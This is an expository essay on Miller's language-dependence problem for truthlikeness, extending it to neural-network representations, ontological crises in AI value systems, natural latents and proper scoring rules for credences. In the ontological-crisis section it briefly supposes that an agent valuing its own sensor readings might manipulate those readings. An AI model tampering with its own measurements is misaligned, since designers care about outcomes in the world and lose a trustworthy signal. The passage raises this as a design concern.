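We can call the weather *minnesotan* if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and *arizonan* if it is either hot and windy or cold and still. Someone who knows whether the weather is hot, whether it is minnesotan and whether it is arizonan can work out whether it is rainy and whether it is windy. If it is cold and minnesotan, for instance, it must be dry.

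| | Original terms | Errors | New terms | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | hot, rainy, windy | 0 | hot, minnesotan, arizonan | 0 |
| Theory A | cold, rainy, windy | 1 | cold, not minnesotan, not arizonan | 3 |
| Theory B | cold, dry, windy | 2 | cold, minnesotan, not arizonan | 2 |
| Theory C | cold, dry, still | 3 | cold, minnesotan, arizonan | 1 |

Theory A is wrong only about heat, but both new terms compare another factor with heat, so it gets those wrong too and its one mistake becomes three. Theory C is wrong about heat, rain and wind, but it is still right that the three match, so its only mistake in the new vocabulary is about heat.

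The distances of the other states don't change, but exchanging these two is enough to change the ranking of statements. The true statement "rainy and windy" allows only the true state and theory A's state. Its average distance is 0.5 in the original terms, but in the new terms it is 1.5, the same as for "any weather at all".

Logic alone gives no reason to prefer either vocabulary, because each can be defined from the other in the same form. The new terms look contrived because their definitions contain "if and only if", but a speaker who started with them would define "rainy" as "hot if and only if minnesotan" and "windy" as "hot if and only if arizonan".

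Measures based on consequences have the same problem if they give basic statements a special role. A simple score subtracts the number of false basic statements from the number of true ones and divides by three. Theory A scores 0.33 in the original terms and −1 in the new ones. Popper's own definition avoids this problem because what follows from a theory doesn't depend on which terms are basic, but it cannot rank false theories.

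The problem is serious for anyone who wants to use truthlikeness to argue that science progresses. Physicists can formulate Newton's theory with different basic quantities and normally regard the versions as equivalent. If one version were closer to the truth than another, truthlikeness would partly measure the choice of formulation.

### Two quantities and two predictions

Miller extended the argument to measured quantities in *The accuracy of predictions* (1975). Popper later published a simple case built by Miller's method. Fitelson (2011), in *Accuracy, Language Dependence and Joyce's Argument for Probabilism*, suggests thinking of the quantities $x$ and $y$ as the velocities of two objects. Define two more quantities from them:

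$$p = y - 2x, \qquad q = 2y - 3x$$

These equations also run backwards, as $x = q - 2p$ and $y = 2q - 3p$, so each pair determines the other.

| | $x$ | $y$ | $p$ | $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Theory 1 | 0.100 | 1.000 | 0.800 | 1.700 |
| Theory 2 | 0.150 | 1.225 | 0.925 | 2.000 |

Theory 1 is more accurate than theory 2 about $x$ and $y$, but less accurate about $p$ and $q$. Theory 2 overestimates the velocities $x$ and $y$ by 0.15 and 0.225, and these errors cancel in $q$, where the error is $2(0.225) - 3(0.15) = 0$. Theory 1's only error is 0.1 in $x$. With no error in $y$ to offset it, it becomes an error of 0.2 in $p$ and 0.3 in $q$.

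Miller's method reverses many such comparisons between false theories. Popper knew of no general way to avoid the problem. He was sure that physics was not "tottering", although he wrote that the result tempted one to say so.

A reply from scientific practice is that nobody should compare raw errors without asking how uncertain the measurements are. Eyre (2023), in *Resolution of the Miller-Popper paradox*, measures the misfit between a prediction $\mathbf{x}$ and an observation $\mathbf{x}_o$ by

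$$J = (\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{x}_o)^T \, C^{-1} (\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{x}_o)$$

This is the simple case in which the prediction itself is exact. The matrix $C$ describes how large the measurement errors are and how they vary together. If the observer switches from $x$ and $y$ to $p$ and $q$, $C$ changes too, and the two changes cancel, so $J$ stays the same. Suppose the errors in $x$ and $y$ are independent and equally large, with variance $a^2$. Then $J$ is $0.01/a^2$ for theory 1 and about $0.073/a^2$ for theory 2, so theory 1 fits better.

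This removes the dependence on vocabulary, but the ranking now depends on the instrument. If another instrument measured $p$ and $q$ directly, with independent and equal errors, $J$ would be $0.13/a^2$ for theory 1 and about $0.006/a^2$ for theory 2, and theory 2 would fit better. This dependence is reasonable for judging agreement with an observation, which was Eyre's aim, but less satisfactory for measuring closeness to the truth, which shouldn't change with the instrument. Eyre accepts that the ranking breaks down for exact predictions and exact observations, but replies that science never has exact predictions or exact observations. The method also requires good estimates of the errors.

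Fitelson applies Miller's argument to credences. Suppose someone gives a claim a credence of 1/2 and its denial 1/4, which do not add up to 1. Credences of 5/8 and 3/8 have a smaller squared error than these whether the claim is true or false. The philosopher James Joyce uses results like this to argue that credences should obey the laws of probability. Fitelson constructs two new quantities for which the original credences have the smaller error in both cases.

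Fitelson's conversion has to be nonlinear, and Pedersen and Glymour object in *What Language Dependence Problem?* that such conversions are not valid here. They might not be, because nonlinear conversions don't generally preserve averages. If a square's side is equally likely to be 1 or 3, its expected length is 2, but its expected area is 5, not the square of 2. Fitelson agrees that this would block his argument if credences were expectations, but he points out that Joyce denies they are.

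### Natural properties, different possibilities and convex concepts

The most direct defence of the original distances is that "hot", "rainy" and "windy" pick out real divisions in nature and "minnesotan" does not. The philosopher David Armstrong held that we learn from mature science which properties are genuine, so the basic terms of the best physics would be our best guess. This defence makes truthlikeness harder to estimate. Suppose we learn only that it is rainy. In the original terms, theory A must be closer to the truth than theory B, because they differ only about rain. This no longer follows if the new terms might be the natural ones, because when the truth is hot, rainy and windy, B has two errors in the new terms and A has three.

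The difficulty can be managed if there is evidence about which properties are natural, such as which of them enter into causal relations. We can then weight the distance in each vocabulary by the probability that its terms are the natural ones, though someone still has to supply that probability. If it is 0.8 for the original terms, theory A's expected distance is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, and theory C's is 2.6.

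Tichý and Oddie deny that the two vocabularies describe the same possibilities, and Kit Fine has defended a similar view. Two states are adjacent if they differ in one basic factor. "Hot, rainy, windy" is adjacent to "cold, rainy, windy", but "hot, minnesotan, arizonan" is not adjacent to "cold, not minnesotan, not arizonan", because they differ in three factors. If both translations were correct, the same two states would be both adjacent and not. So at least one translation must be wrong, and Miller's two measurements are not of the same theory.

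The proof works only if adjacency belongs to the states themselves. Miller's defenders can say that it belongs to our descriptions of them, which removes the contradiction. Physicists can base classical mechanics on mass and position or on mass and momentum, and if we accept the proof, the two versions might not be about the same possibilities. Two groups of forecasters could make corresponding conjectures about the same weather, and one group would be close to its truth while the other was far from its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that a realist who wants to avoid this must say after all that some vocabularies are better than others.

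Peter Gärdenfors's theory of concepts (2000) might provide a test. He proposes that natural properties are convex regions of a space of qualities, meaning that anything between two members of a region also belongs to it. If the eight weather states are the corners of a cube, the hot states form a convex face, but the minnesotan states form two opposite edges, which together are not convex. "Hot, rainy, windy" and "cold, dry, windy" are both minnesotan, but "hot, dry, windy", which lies between them, is not.

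However, in a cube built from the new terms, "minnesotan" is a face and "rainy" is two opposite edges. We therefore cannot use convexity to choose between the cubes. Gärdenfors can appeal to psychological and linguistic evidence about which qualities people treat as similar, but the resulting measure is of closeness as people perceive it.

A practical purpose can also be a reason to prefer one vocabulary. A walker deciding whether to wear a raincoat has reason to count errors about rain but not errors about minnesotan weather. This gives a definite distance, but a walker deciding whether to bring a kite gets a different one. That may be enough for engineering, but it is not the single, purpose-free distance that Popper wanted.

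### Coordinates inside a network

Miller's equations apply directly to neural networks, although he had scientific theories in mind. Suppose one network stores $x$ and $y$ and computes its output from them. Another stores $p$ and $q$, and its next layer converts them back to $x$ and $y$ before doing the same computation. The networks give identical outputs for every input, but an engineer who measured the distance of an internal state from the correct one would rank the table's two theories in one order using the first network and in the opposite order using the second.

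Training does not necessarily remove this freedom. Suppose the pictures in a collection vary in two hidden factors, $a$ and $b$, which are independent and follow the same bell curve centered at zero. Then $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(a-b)/\sqrt{2}$ are also independent and follow that bell curve. A model that uses these mixtures can generate the same pictures with the same frequencies, so you can't tell from the pictures, however many you have, which pair of factors is the original.

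Locatello and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that for any set of two or more independent factors, infinitely many one-to-one transformations mix all the factors together without changing their distribution. Learning from unlabelled data therefore cannot identify the original factors without further assumptions about the model or the data. They also trained more than 12,000 models and found that random starting values and training settings often mattered more than the choice of method.

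Khemakhem and colleagues (2020) later proved, in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, that a model can recover the factors, up to their order and a separate rescaling of each, if it also observes something that changes their distribution enough, such as the time or a class label. In the two-factor example, this helps because the mixtures become correlated on days when $a$ varies twice as widely as $b$, while $a$ and $b$ remain independent. This resembles the search for evidence of natural properties, with independent variation under changing conditions as the test of naturalness. The theorem guarantees recovery of the original factors only if they pass that test.

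### The price of ignoring vocabulary

Engineers can avoid internal coordinates by comparing a model's predicted probabilities with the target's. The Kullback–Leibler divergence depends only on the two probabilities that each outcome receives, so renaming the outcomes one to one does not change it. The table shows three forecasts that each assign a probability of 0.6 to the true state, "hot, rainy, windy", and the remaining 0.4 to a single false state.

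| State that receives 0.4 | Divergence of forecast from truth | Expected errors, original terms | Expected errors, new terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot, rainy, still | 0.51 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Cold, rainy, windy | 0.51 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Cold, dry, still | 0.51 | 1.2 | 0.4 |

The divergence is the same in both vocabularies, but it is also the same for all three forecasts, because it does not depend on how similar the state that received the misplaced probability is to the true state.

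No measure can both be unaffected by every renaming of states and rank some false states as nearer to the truth than others. For any two false states, some renaming swaps them and leaves every other state unchanged, so a measure that no renaming affects must rank the two equally. Anyone who wants a measure to reflect nearness must therefore choose a vocabulary, or at least a distance between outcomes, and defend the choice.

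### Values in an outdated vocabulary

A value model depends on vocabulary too. Suppose a walker values dry weather at 1 and rainy weather at 0, whatever the temperature. In the new terms, dry weather is cold and minnesotan or hot and not minnesotan, so minnesotan weather is good when cold and bad when hot. A learner that uses the new terms and assumes each factor adds or subtracts a fixed amount of value cannot represent this simple preference.

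The problem becomes more serious when a system replaces its model of the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (De Blanc, 2011) calls the set of states and objects in an agent's model its *ontology*. An *ontological crisis* occurs when the agent adopts a new ontology in which its old goal may no longer be well defined. For example, an agent might aim to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, it needs another way to tell which states satisfy the goal.

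An agent could avoid the crisis by valuing only its own sensor readings, which stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about what happens in the world, and an agent might manipulate the readings instead.

He proposes instead to translate each new state into old ones. The translation $\phi$ gives a probability $\phi(o \mid s)$ to each old state $o$ for every new state $s$, and the new value is the average of the old values:

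$$U'(s) = \sum_o \phi(o \mid s)\, U(o)$$

A program searches for $\phi$ together with a translation in the other direction, so that each model can replace the other. Translating a state, predicting the effect of an action in the other model and translating back should give nearly the same result as predicting directly. The sensor readings should match as well. The program adjusts both translations to minimize the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences between the direct and translated predictions.

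In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. The table gives the best translation from ten runs of the search. The last column adds a different goal to the example, with old values of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 from left to right.

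| New position | Old position | New value: reach the right end | New value: further right is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The original goal carries over as hoped, because the sensors identify both ends and the goal assigns no value to the middle, where all the uncertainty is. The graded goal is less clear. Evenly spaced values would be 0, 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1, but the agent's old values don't determine whether these or the translated ones are right. The translation also loses information, since an agent that starts in the middle position has only a 28% chance of returning there after translating to the old model and back.

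De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is impractical for large ontologies. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same. A deeper limitation is that it matches states by what they predict, regardless of what matters about them. Suppose an agent values gold and later discovers that some of what it called gold is pyrite. If the old model predicted the same behaviour for both, the method would probably translate both as "gold" and give pyrite the same value. People would usually say that they had wanted real gold all along, but the translation doesn't include that judgement.

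### Natural latents

Translation would be easier if different learners tended to settle on the same concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove conditions under which one learner can be sure that another has the information needed to reconstruct its concept. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each agent explains the connection between the parts with a hidden variable, or *latent*. Alice's latent is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

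- *Mediation.* Once the latent is known, $X_1$ gives no further information about $X_2$.
- *Redundancy.* Either part alone is enough to work out the latent.

When a gas is at equilibrium, measuring either of two separated regions gives a good estimate of the temperature. Given the temperature, the detailed motions in the two regions are nearly independent. Temperature is therefore approximately a natural latent of the two regions.

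If Alice's latent is natural, then any latent that Bob uses to explain the connection between $X_1$ and $X_2$ determines hers. When the conditions hold exactly, redundancy means Alice can calculate the same value from $X_1$ or from $X_2$. Once Bob's latent is known, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so her two calculations are too. Independent quantities that always agree can't vary, so Bob's latent must fix Alice's value.

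The converse also holds. Bob might use $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his latent, since the two parts are independent given either one. Alice can therefore be sure that Bob's latent determines hers only if each part alone determines her latent, which is the redundancy condition.

Real cases are approximate, and Wentworth and Lorell bound the resulting error. They measure how far Bob's latent falls short of mediation by a divergence $\epsilon_{med}$. A second number, $\epsilon_{red}$, limits how uncertain Alice's latent $\Lambda_A$ remains when only one of the parts is known. Its remaining uncertainty given Bob's latent $\Lambda_B$ then satisfies

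$$H(\Lambda_A \mid \Lambda_B) \leq \epsilon_{med} + 2\epsilon_{red}$$

Here $H$ is entropy in bits, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. In their example, someone tosses a coin in two batches of 1,000, with every bias equally likely beforehand. Alice's latent is whether heads or tails came up more often in the first batch, and Bob's is the bias. The bias mediates exactly, and the second batch leaves about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent. The theorem therefore guarantees that the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about it.

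This guarantee applies to the average. Most of the uncertainty comes from nearly fair coins, where knowing the bias barely helps predict which side won. A translation between two learners' concepts could likewise be excellent on average but unreliable in borderline cases.

The theorem also does not solve Miller's problem, because two agents can share a concept and still disagree about which guess is closer to the truth. If Alice and Bob both use natural latents, each agent's latent determines the other's, but the two can still differ by any one-to-one renaming. Alice might use temperature and Bob its inverse. If the true temperature is 200 kelvin, a guess of 100 is closer than a guess of 350 on Alice's scale. On Bob's scale, the true value is 0.005 and the guesses are 0.010 and about 0.003, so the second guess is closer.

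Natural latents also don't always exist. An exact one exists only if $X_1$ and $X_2$ share some feature with certainty and are otherwise independent. The agents must also agree on how to divide what they observe. For 1,000 rolls of a biased die, the guaranteed accuracy is poor if every roll counts as a separate part and much better if the rolls are split into two batches of 500. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem doesn't imply that what people value is a natural latent of parts of the world about which the old and new models agree, so for a value model someone would have to show this separately.

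### Evidence that learners converge

Wentworth and Lorell argue that concepts largely converge in practice. Small children learn a new word from a few examples, so they must already have narrowed down what it could mean. Researchers looking inside neural networks find concepts that people recognise, and engineers can combine parts of separately trained networks. This evidence suggests convergence but doesn't test mediation or redundancy.

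Jha and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. An embedding is the list of numbers with which a model represents a text. They trained a translator between different models' embeddings without showing it the same text embedded by both models. In the best cases, the translated embeddings had a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the correct ones, where 1 means they point in the same direction. This would be very unlikely if the models arranged texts in unrelated ways.

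Paulo and Belrose found much less agreement about individual concepts in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025). A sparse autoencoder breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features, which researchers then try to interpret. Paulo and Belrose trained these autoencoders on the same language model and the same data, changing only the random starting values. Only about 30% of the features in one large autoencoder also appeared in the others. Two models can therefore arrange texts in similar ways even though neither has a unique list of concepts that researchers can extract, and a value function written in terms of one list might have no exact equivalent in another.

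## Scoring degrees of belief by how near they are to the truth

Someone who is unsure divides their credence among several possible answers, some nearer to the truth than others. To grade them, we need a scoring rule as well as a distance between answers. The rule turns their credences and the true answer into a penalty. Philosophers disagree about whether the penalty can reflect distance without giving people a reason to hold credences that their evidence doesn't support.

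### The Brier and logarithmic scores

Most of the debate concerns two scores from the early 1950s. Let $p_i$ be the credence in answer $i$, let answer $j$ be the true one, and let $t_i$ be 1 for the true answer and 0 for every other. The Brier score and the logarithmic score are

$$B_j(p) = \sum_i (t_i - p_i)^2, \qquad L_j(p) = -\ln p_j$$

Lower is better for both the Brier score and the logarithmic score, and a forecaster who is certain of the truth scores 0 on both. Suppose one forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.25, another gives it 0.75, and the day stays dry. Neither forecaster was certain, so neither was simply wrong, but the first did better. Their Brier scores are 0.125 and 1.125, and their logarithmic scores are 0.29 and 1.39.

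The logarithmic score depends only on a person's credence in the true answer, and it is infinite if that credence is zero. The Brier score also depends on how the person divides the remaining credence among the false answers. Douven, in *Scoring in Context*, imagines three colleagues who each give a credence of 0.4 to the eventual winner of a three-way election. David and Emma divide the remaining 0.6 between the losers as 0.1 and 0.5, while Frank gives each loser 0.3. All three have a logarithmic score of 0.92, but Frank has a Brier score of 0.54 and the others have 0.62. For any fixed credence in the truth, an even spread over the false answers gives the lowest Brier score.

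### Why propriety matters

Someone with credences $p$ can calculate the penalty to expect from any credences $q$ by averaging over the possible truths:

$$\mathbf{E}_p[S(q)] = \sum_i p_i\, S_i(q)$$

A score is *proper* if no $q$ ever has a lower expected penalty than $p$ itself, and *strictly proper* if every other $q$ has a higher one. The Brier and logarithmic scores are both strictly proper. (For the logarithmic score, the extra expected penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D(p \parallel q)$.)

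The absolute error is improper, though it looks just as reasonable. Suppose your credence in rain is 0.6. If the penalty is the gap between your credence and the truth value, your expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. Becoming certain of rain would lower it to 0.4. If we square the gaps, the expected penalty is 0.24 for keeping 0.6 and 0.4 for certainty, so you have no reason to change.

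A forecaster who is paid according to an improper score has a reason to misreport their beliefs. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call propriety essential in forecast evaluation. They also point out that it is useful for fitting models. With enough data, the parameters with the best average score under a strictly proper rule approach the true ones.

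Philosophers are more concerned with how people assess their own credences. If your credence in a claim is 0.6 and you want to minimize your expected absolute error, you should become certain of the claim, even with no new evidence. Sarah Moss objects that improper scores, such as absolute error, could lead people to change their credences in this way. Recent versions of Joyce's argument that credences should obey the laws of probability also assume that the score is proper.

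### Equal penalties for unequal errors

The two standard scores, Brier and logarithmic, don't depend on how far a wrong answer is from the truth. When there are eight planets, certainty that there are nine and certainty that there are nine billion both have a Brier score of 2 and an infinite logarithmic score.

This is reasonable for an election, where neither loser is closer to having won. But suppose David and Emma are predicting a student's grade, and the student gets a C. David gave 0.5 to a B and 0.1 to an A, and Emma did the reverse. David seems closer to the truth, yet both standard scores rate the two equally.

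Joyce considered this objection in 1998. Suppose Copernicus was as confident that the earth's orbit is a circle as Kepler was that it is an ellipse. Both were wrong, because the moon and the other planets pull the earth slightly off an ellipse, but Kepler was closer. Joyce replied that Kepler's belief brings other true beliefs with it, for example that the earth's average distance from the sun differs between seasons. If we score all of their beliefs, Kepler should score better than Copernicus, even if the score ignores how close a false belief is to the truth.

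Oddie tests this reply in *What Accuracy Could Not Be* (2019) by counting how many answers a person gets right. In the weather example without wind, the four states give 15 possible answers, from single states such as "hot and dry" to the tautology. If the truth is hot and rainy, someone certain that it is hot and dry is right about 7 answers and wrong about 8, and so is someone certain that it is cold and dry. The totals are equal because the first person's being right about "hot" is offset by the second's being right about "hot if and only if rainy". Popper's definition failed on the same kind of count. Joyce's reply therefore works only if some true beliefs matter more than others.

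Hilary Greaves and David Wallace had suggested in 2006 that weights could do this. A weighted score adds up the penalties for all answers $A$, whether or not they describe a single state:

$$D(p) = \sum_A \lambda_A \, d(p(A), t_A)$$

Here $\lambda_A$ is the weight of $A$, $t_A$ is its truth value and $d$ is the penalty for a single credence. If "hot", "cold", "rainy" and "dry" share all the weight equally, certainty of "hot and dry" receives a total penalty of 1/2 and certainty of "cold and dry" receives 1. Weights can therefore rank certain beliefs by their distance from the truth, but a difficulty arises for people who are not certain.

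### Oddie's theorem

Oddie proves that no score of this weighted kind can be proper and also meet two conditions on nearness:

- *Weak proximity.* Take any set of states and a person who gives some credence to each of them and none to any other state. Moving all the credence to the state in the set that is nearest to the truth never raises the penalty.
- *Substitution.* Suppose a person moves all the credence in one state to another that previously had none. The penalty stays the same if the two states are equally near the truth, and falls if the new one is nearer.

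Together they make up *strict proximity*. The theorem assumes that credences satisfy the laws of probability. The penalty $d$ must range from 0 to 1 and shrink as a credence approaches the truth value. It must also be symmetric, so that a credence of 0.7 in a truth receives the same penalty as a credence of 0.3 in a falsehood. The weights must be nonnegative and add up to 1, and the tautology cannot have all the weight.

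The weights may be constant, or they may vary with the truth. If they are constant, answers with the same position in the space of states must have equal weights. Each single state then has weight $s$; "hot", "cold", "rainy" and "dry" each have weight $a$; "hot if and only if rainy" and its denial each have weight $b$; and the denial of each single state has weight $n$. If the weights vary, answers closer to the truth must have larger weights.

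The proof starts with the penalty $c$ for a credence of 1/2. Someone with a credence of 1/2 in rain expects a penalty of $c$ if they keep that credence and 1/2 if they become certain, so propriety requires $c \leq 1/2$. A further step shows that $c$ cannot equal 1/2. Two errors of 1/2 therefore always have a smaller total penalty than one error of 1. For the Brier score, $c$ is 1/4.

Next, compare certainty of "hot and dry" with an even split between "hot and dry" and "cold and rainy". Both states are one error from the truth, so weak proximity requires that certainty cost no more than the split. With constant weights, however, the difference is

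$$D(\text{certainty}) - D(\text{split}) = (1 - 2c)(s + 2a + n)$$

The certain person is completely right about heat and completely wrong about rain, while the other is half wrong about each. Since $1 - 2c$ is positive, the certain person receives a larger penalty unless $s$, $a$ and $n$ are all zero.

That would leave only the two answers with weight $b$ and the tautology, which everyone gets right. Certainty of "hot and dry" is wrong about both weight-$b$ answers, so its penalty is $2b$. An even split between "hot and dry" and "cold and dry" gives each weight-$b$ answer a credence of 1/2, so its penalty is only $2bc$. Moving half the credence to a state twice as far from the truth has therefore lowered the penalty, which contradicts weak proximity.

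Weights that vary with the truth fail for a related reason. The first comparison forces several weights to zero, including those of "hot" and "dry". But "hot" is closer to the truth than "dry", so its weight should be larger.

With equal weights on all 15 answers, the Brier score gives a penalty of 0.53 to certainty of "hot and dry", one of the false states nearest the truth. The penalty is only 0.36 (Oddie gives 0.35) for spreading credence evenly over all three false states, although one of them is wrong about everything.

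Dropping the upper limit on penalties doesn't help much, because certainty of a false state then usually receives an infinite penalty, however near that state is to the truth. Oddie leaves open whether a score that is not a weighted sum could meet all the conditions. Pettigrew (2022), in *Accuracy-First Epistemology Without Additivity*, strengthens the accuracy arguments so that they no longer assume a weighted sum. Using another kind of score would therefore not require giving up those arguments, but someone would still have to find one that meets all the conditions.

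### Scoring "at most" propositions

Schoenfield (2022), in *Accuracy and Verisimilitude*, accepts the proof but argues that weak proximity demands too much. On this view, someone who values nearness need only hold that credences nearer the truth score better when other things are equal. A proper score can meet this condition by giving weight to the propositions that determine distance.

For numbers of planets, Schoenfield gives equal weight to every proposition of the form "there are at most $k$ planets" and none to any other. Two planet counts disagree about exactly as many of these propositions as the difference between them. Seven and eight disagree only about "at most seven", while one and eight disagree about seven such propositions. Using squared errors, the penalty when the true number is $j$ is

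$$R_j(p) = \sum_k \bigl(P(\leq k) - T_{kj}\bigr)^2$$

where $P(\leq k)$ is the total credence in $k$ or fewer planets, and $T_{kj}$ is 1 if $k \geq j$ and 0 otherwise.

Suppose there are eight planets, and someone has credence 0.9 that there are eight. If they put the other 0.1 on there being seven, their credence is off by 0.1 for one proposition of the form "there are at least n planets", and the squared-error penalty is 0.01. If they put it on there being only one, their credence is off by 0.1 for seven such propositions, and the penalty is 0.07. The ordinary Brier score is 0.02 in both cases.

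Apart from a constant divisor, this is the formula for the *ranked probability score*, which forecasters use for ordered categories. Epstein proposed it in 1969, and Murphy proved it strictly proper the same year. Comparing the formulas shows the match, which Schoenfield does not discuss. For the three colleagues' grade predictions, Douven calculates scores of 0.185 for David, 0.225 for Frank and 0.305 for Emma, which is the order we would expect.

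The score is proper because each term is a squared error on a yes-or-no question, and a sum of proper scores is proper. In one of Schoenfield's examples, the evidence supports a credence of 0.9 in eight planets and 0.1 in one planet, and rules out every other number. A proper score gives you no incentive to move the 0.1 to seven, even though eight is probably right and seven is closer to it than one is.

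| Credences | Penalty if there are 8 | Penalty if there is 1 | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on eight, 0.1 on one | 0.07 | 5.67 | 0.63 |
| 0.9 on eight, 0.1 on seven | 0.01 | 6.81 | 0.69 |

Moving the credence would probably lower the penalty slightly, but the larger increase if there is one planet outweighs this. If the penalty used absolute errors instead of squared ones, moving the credence would lower the expected penalty from 1.26 to 0.78, so the move would look worthwhile.

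Any fault in the chosen distance carries over to the score. Being certain that there are nine planets scores 1, while being certain that there are nine billion scores almost nine billion. Even a credence of one in ten thousand in nine billion planets adds about 90 to the score. Anyone who finds this excessive needs a different distance, such as one based on ratios. With ordered categories, the distance depends on how many categories there are. If the university adds a grade between B and C and David gives it no credence, his score rises from 0.185 to 0.243, although he has not changed his mind.

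For a quantity such as temperature, the sum becomes an integral. Gneiting and Raftery suggest that this *continuous ranked probability score* might serve as a standard for forecasts of numerical quantities. If $F(x)$ is the forecast probability of a value no greater than $x$, $T_y(x)$ is 1 when $x$ is at least the true value $y$ and 0 otherwise, and $X$ and $X'$ are two independent draws from the forecast, the score is

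$$\int \bigl(F(x) - T_y(x)\bigr)^2 dx = \mathbf{E}|X - y| - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{E}|X - X'|$$

The first term is the forecast's average distance from the truth, and the second is a discount for spread. The same split applies to the planet score. If a statement leaves several numbers equally open, the first term is the plain average that Tichý and Oddie use for statements. This link is an inference from the formulas, not a published result. The first term alone is improper, but the discount makes the full score proper.

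Schoenfield's results cover distances that count disagreements and leave open whether every space of states has a suitable score. McCutcheon proves in *A Note on Verisimilitude and Accuracy* that every finite space has one. For each pair of states, the construction treats the two as a single state and applies the logarithmic score. It then adds the results, with larger weights for closer pairs. Credence in a state near the truth thus counts partly as credence in the truth. With a weight of $1/(1 + \text{distance})$, the penalties for the grade predictions are 0.74 for David, 0.76 for Frank and 0.84 for Emma.

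McCutcheon's guarantee applies only to people who give the truth some credence. With three or more states, certainty in any false state again gets an infinite penalty, so this score treats someone certain that there are nine planets the same as someone certain that there are nine billion. Whether a bounded score could give the same guarantee is an open question.

### When spreading credence beats being near

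The discount for spread can outweigh nearness. Suppose the true number of planets is three and the possible numbers run from one to five.

| Credences | Average distance from truth | Ordinary Brier score | "At most" score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain of 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Half on 2, half on 4 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Half on 1, half on 5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Certain of 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The first two rows are Schoenfield's counterexample to weak proximity. In both, all the credence is one planet away from the truth, but the even split gets half the penalty. Schoenfield sees nothing wrong with this, since someone can value both nearness and an even spread over falsehoods. The third row is harder to accept. Someone who splits credence between one and five planets has none within one planet of the truth, yet gets no larger a penalty than someone who is certain of four.

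Dunn (2018), in *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules*, gives a more direct defense of the preference for spreading credence. Someone certain of one falsehood has overcommitted to it. Someone who spreads the same credence over several falsehoods gives less to each, though no more to the truth. In the two-factor weather example, if only the credences in "hot" and "rainy" are scored, certainty of "hot and dry" has a squared error of 1, while an even spread over the three false states has a squared error of 0.89.

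Dunn's argument shows that the preference is reasonable, but not that accuracy requires it. The total credence in falsehoods is 1 in both cases. Spreading it lowers the penalty only if one large error is penalized more than several small ones with the same total. Propriety is a good reason to accept that assumption, but the assumption doesn't follow from the idea of being close to the truth. Schoenfield adds a practical reason, which is that an even spread over falsehoods loses less money on average when we don't know what bets a person will face.

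The dispute resembles the one over Oddie's uniform distance condition for statements, but with the effect reversed. Niiniluoto's measure penalizes a statement for the information lost by leaving two equally distant states open, while the "at most" score rewards someone for the caution of spreading credence over both.

An unequal spread can also lead to odd results. Suppose, in a case based on one of Schoenfield's, that there are three planets and someone has credence 0.91 in one planet, 0.01 in two, 0.03 in four and 0.05 in five. If the person swaps the credences in two and five, more credence is near the truth, but the penalty rises from 1.68 to 1.75. This happens because the swap moves more credence below three, where the error is already large. Schoenfield shows that the nearer credences always score better if the credence in the truth is the same and they are at least as evenly spread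 over the false propositions that count.

The choice of propositions matters too. Giving weight to every proposition of the form "between $m$ and $n$ planets", which includes exact numbers, can fail to reward being nearer to the truth. Suppose there is one planet and the possible numbers run from one to four. Certainty of three is then wrong about 6 of the 10 such propositions, and so is certainty of four. Numbers in the middle of the range belong to more of these propositions than numbers at the ends, which cancels the advantage of being nearer. "At most" propositions avoid this problem.

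### Weights that depend on the truth

A simpler score would multiply each answer's squared error by that answer's distance from the truth. The weights would then depend on which answer is true. Douven proves that every score of this kind is improper if false answers farther from the truth have larger weights.

For one such choice of weights, David expects a penalty of 0.123 from his credences of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 in the grades A, B and C. He could lower the expected penalty to 0.118 by changing his credences to 0.146, 0.548 and 0.306. He would then have a reason to change them again, and he would eventually settle at 0.083, 0.833 and 0.083. Emma and Frank would end up with the same credences, although they started with different ones. The final credences depend only on the weights, so if the three used this score to assess their own credences, they would lose whatever they had learned about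 the student.

Douven concludes that we shouldn't use these scores for self-assessment, but that they may be acceptable for evaluating past performance. A television network choosing a weather forecaster could apply one to the candidates' old forecasts, since a scoring rule the candidates didn't know about can't have influenced those forecasts.

A score with varying weights can still be proper. Janda (2023), in *A scoring rule and global inaccuracy measure for contingent varying importance*, discusses Levinstein's 2019 theorem that such weights make a proper penalty improper. Janda instead starts with an improper penalty, chosen so that adding the weights makes the whole score proper. The method is meant to let a proposition's importance depend on what is true, not to reward nearness to the truth, so it doesn't by itself answer Oddie.

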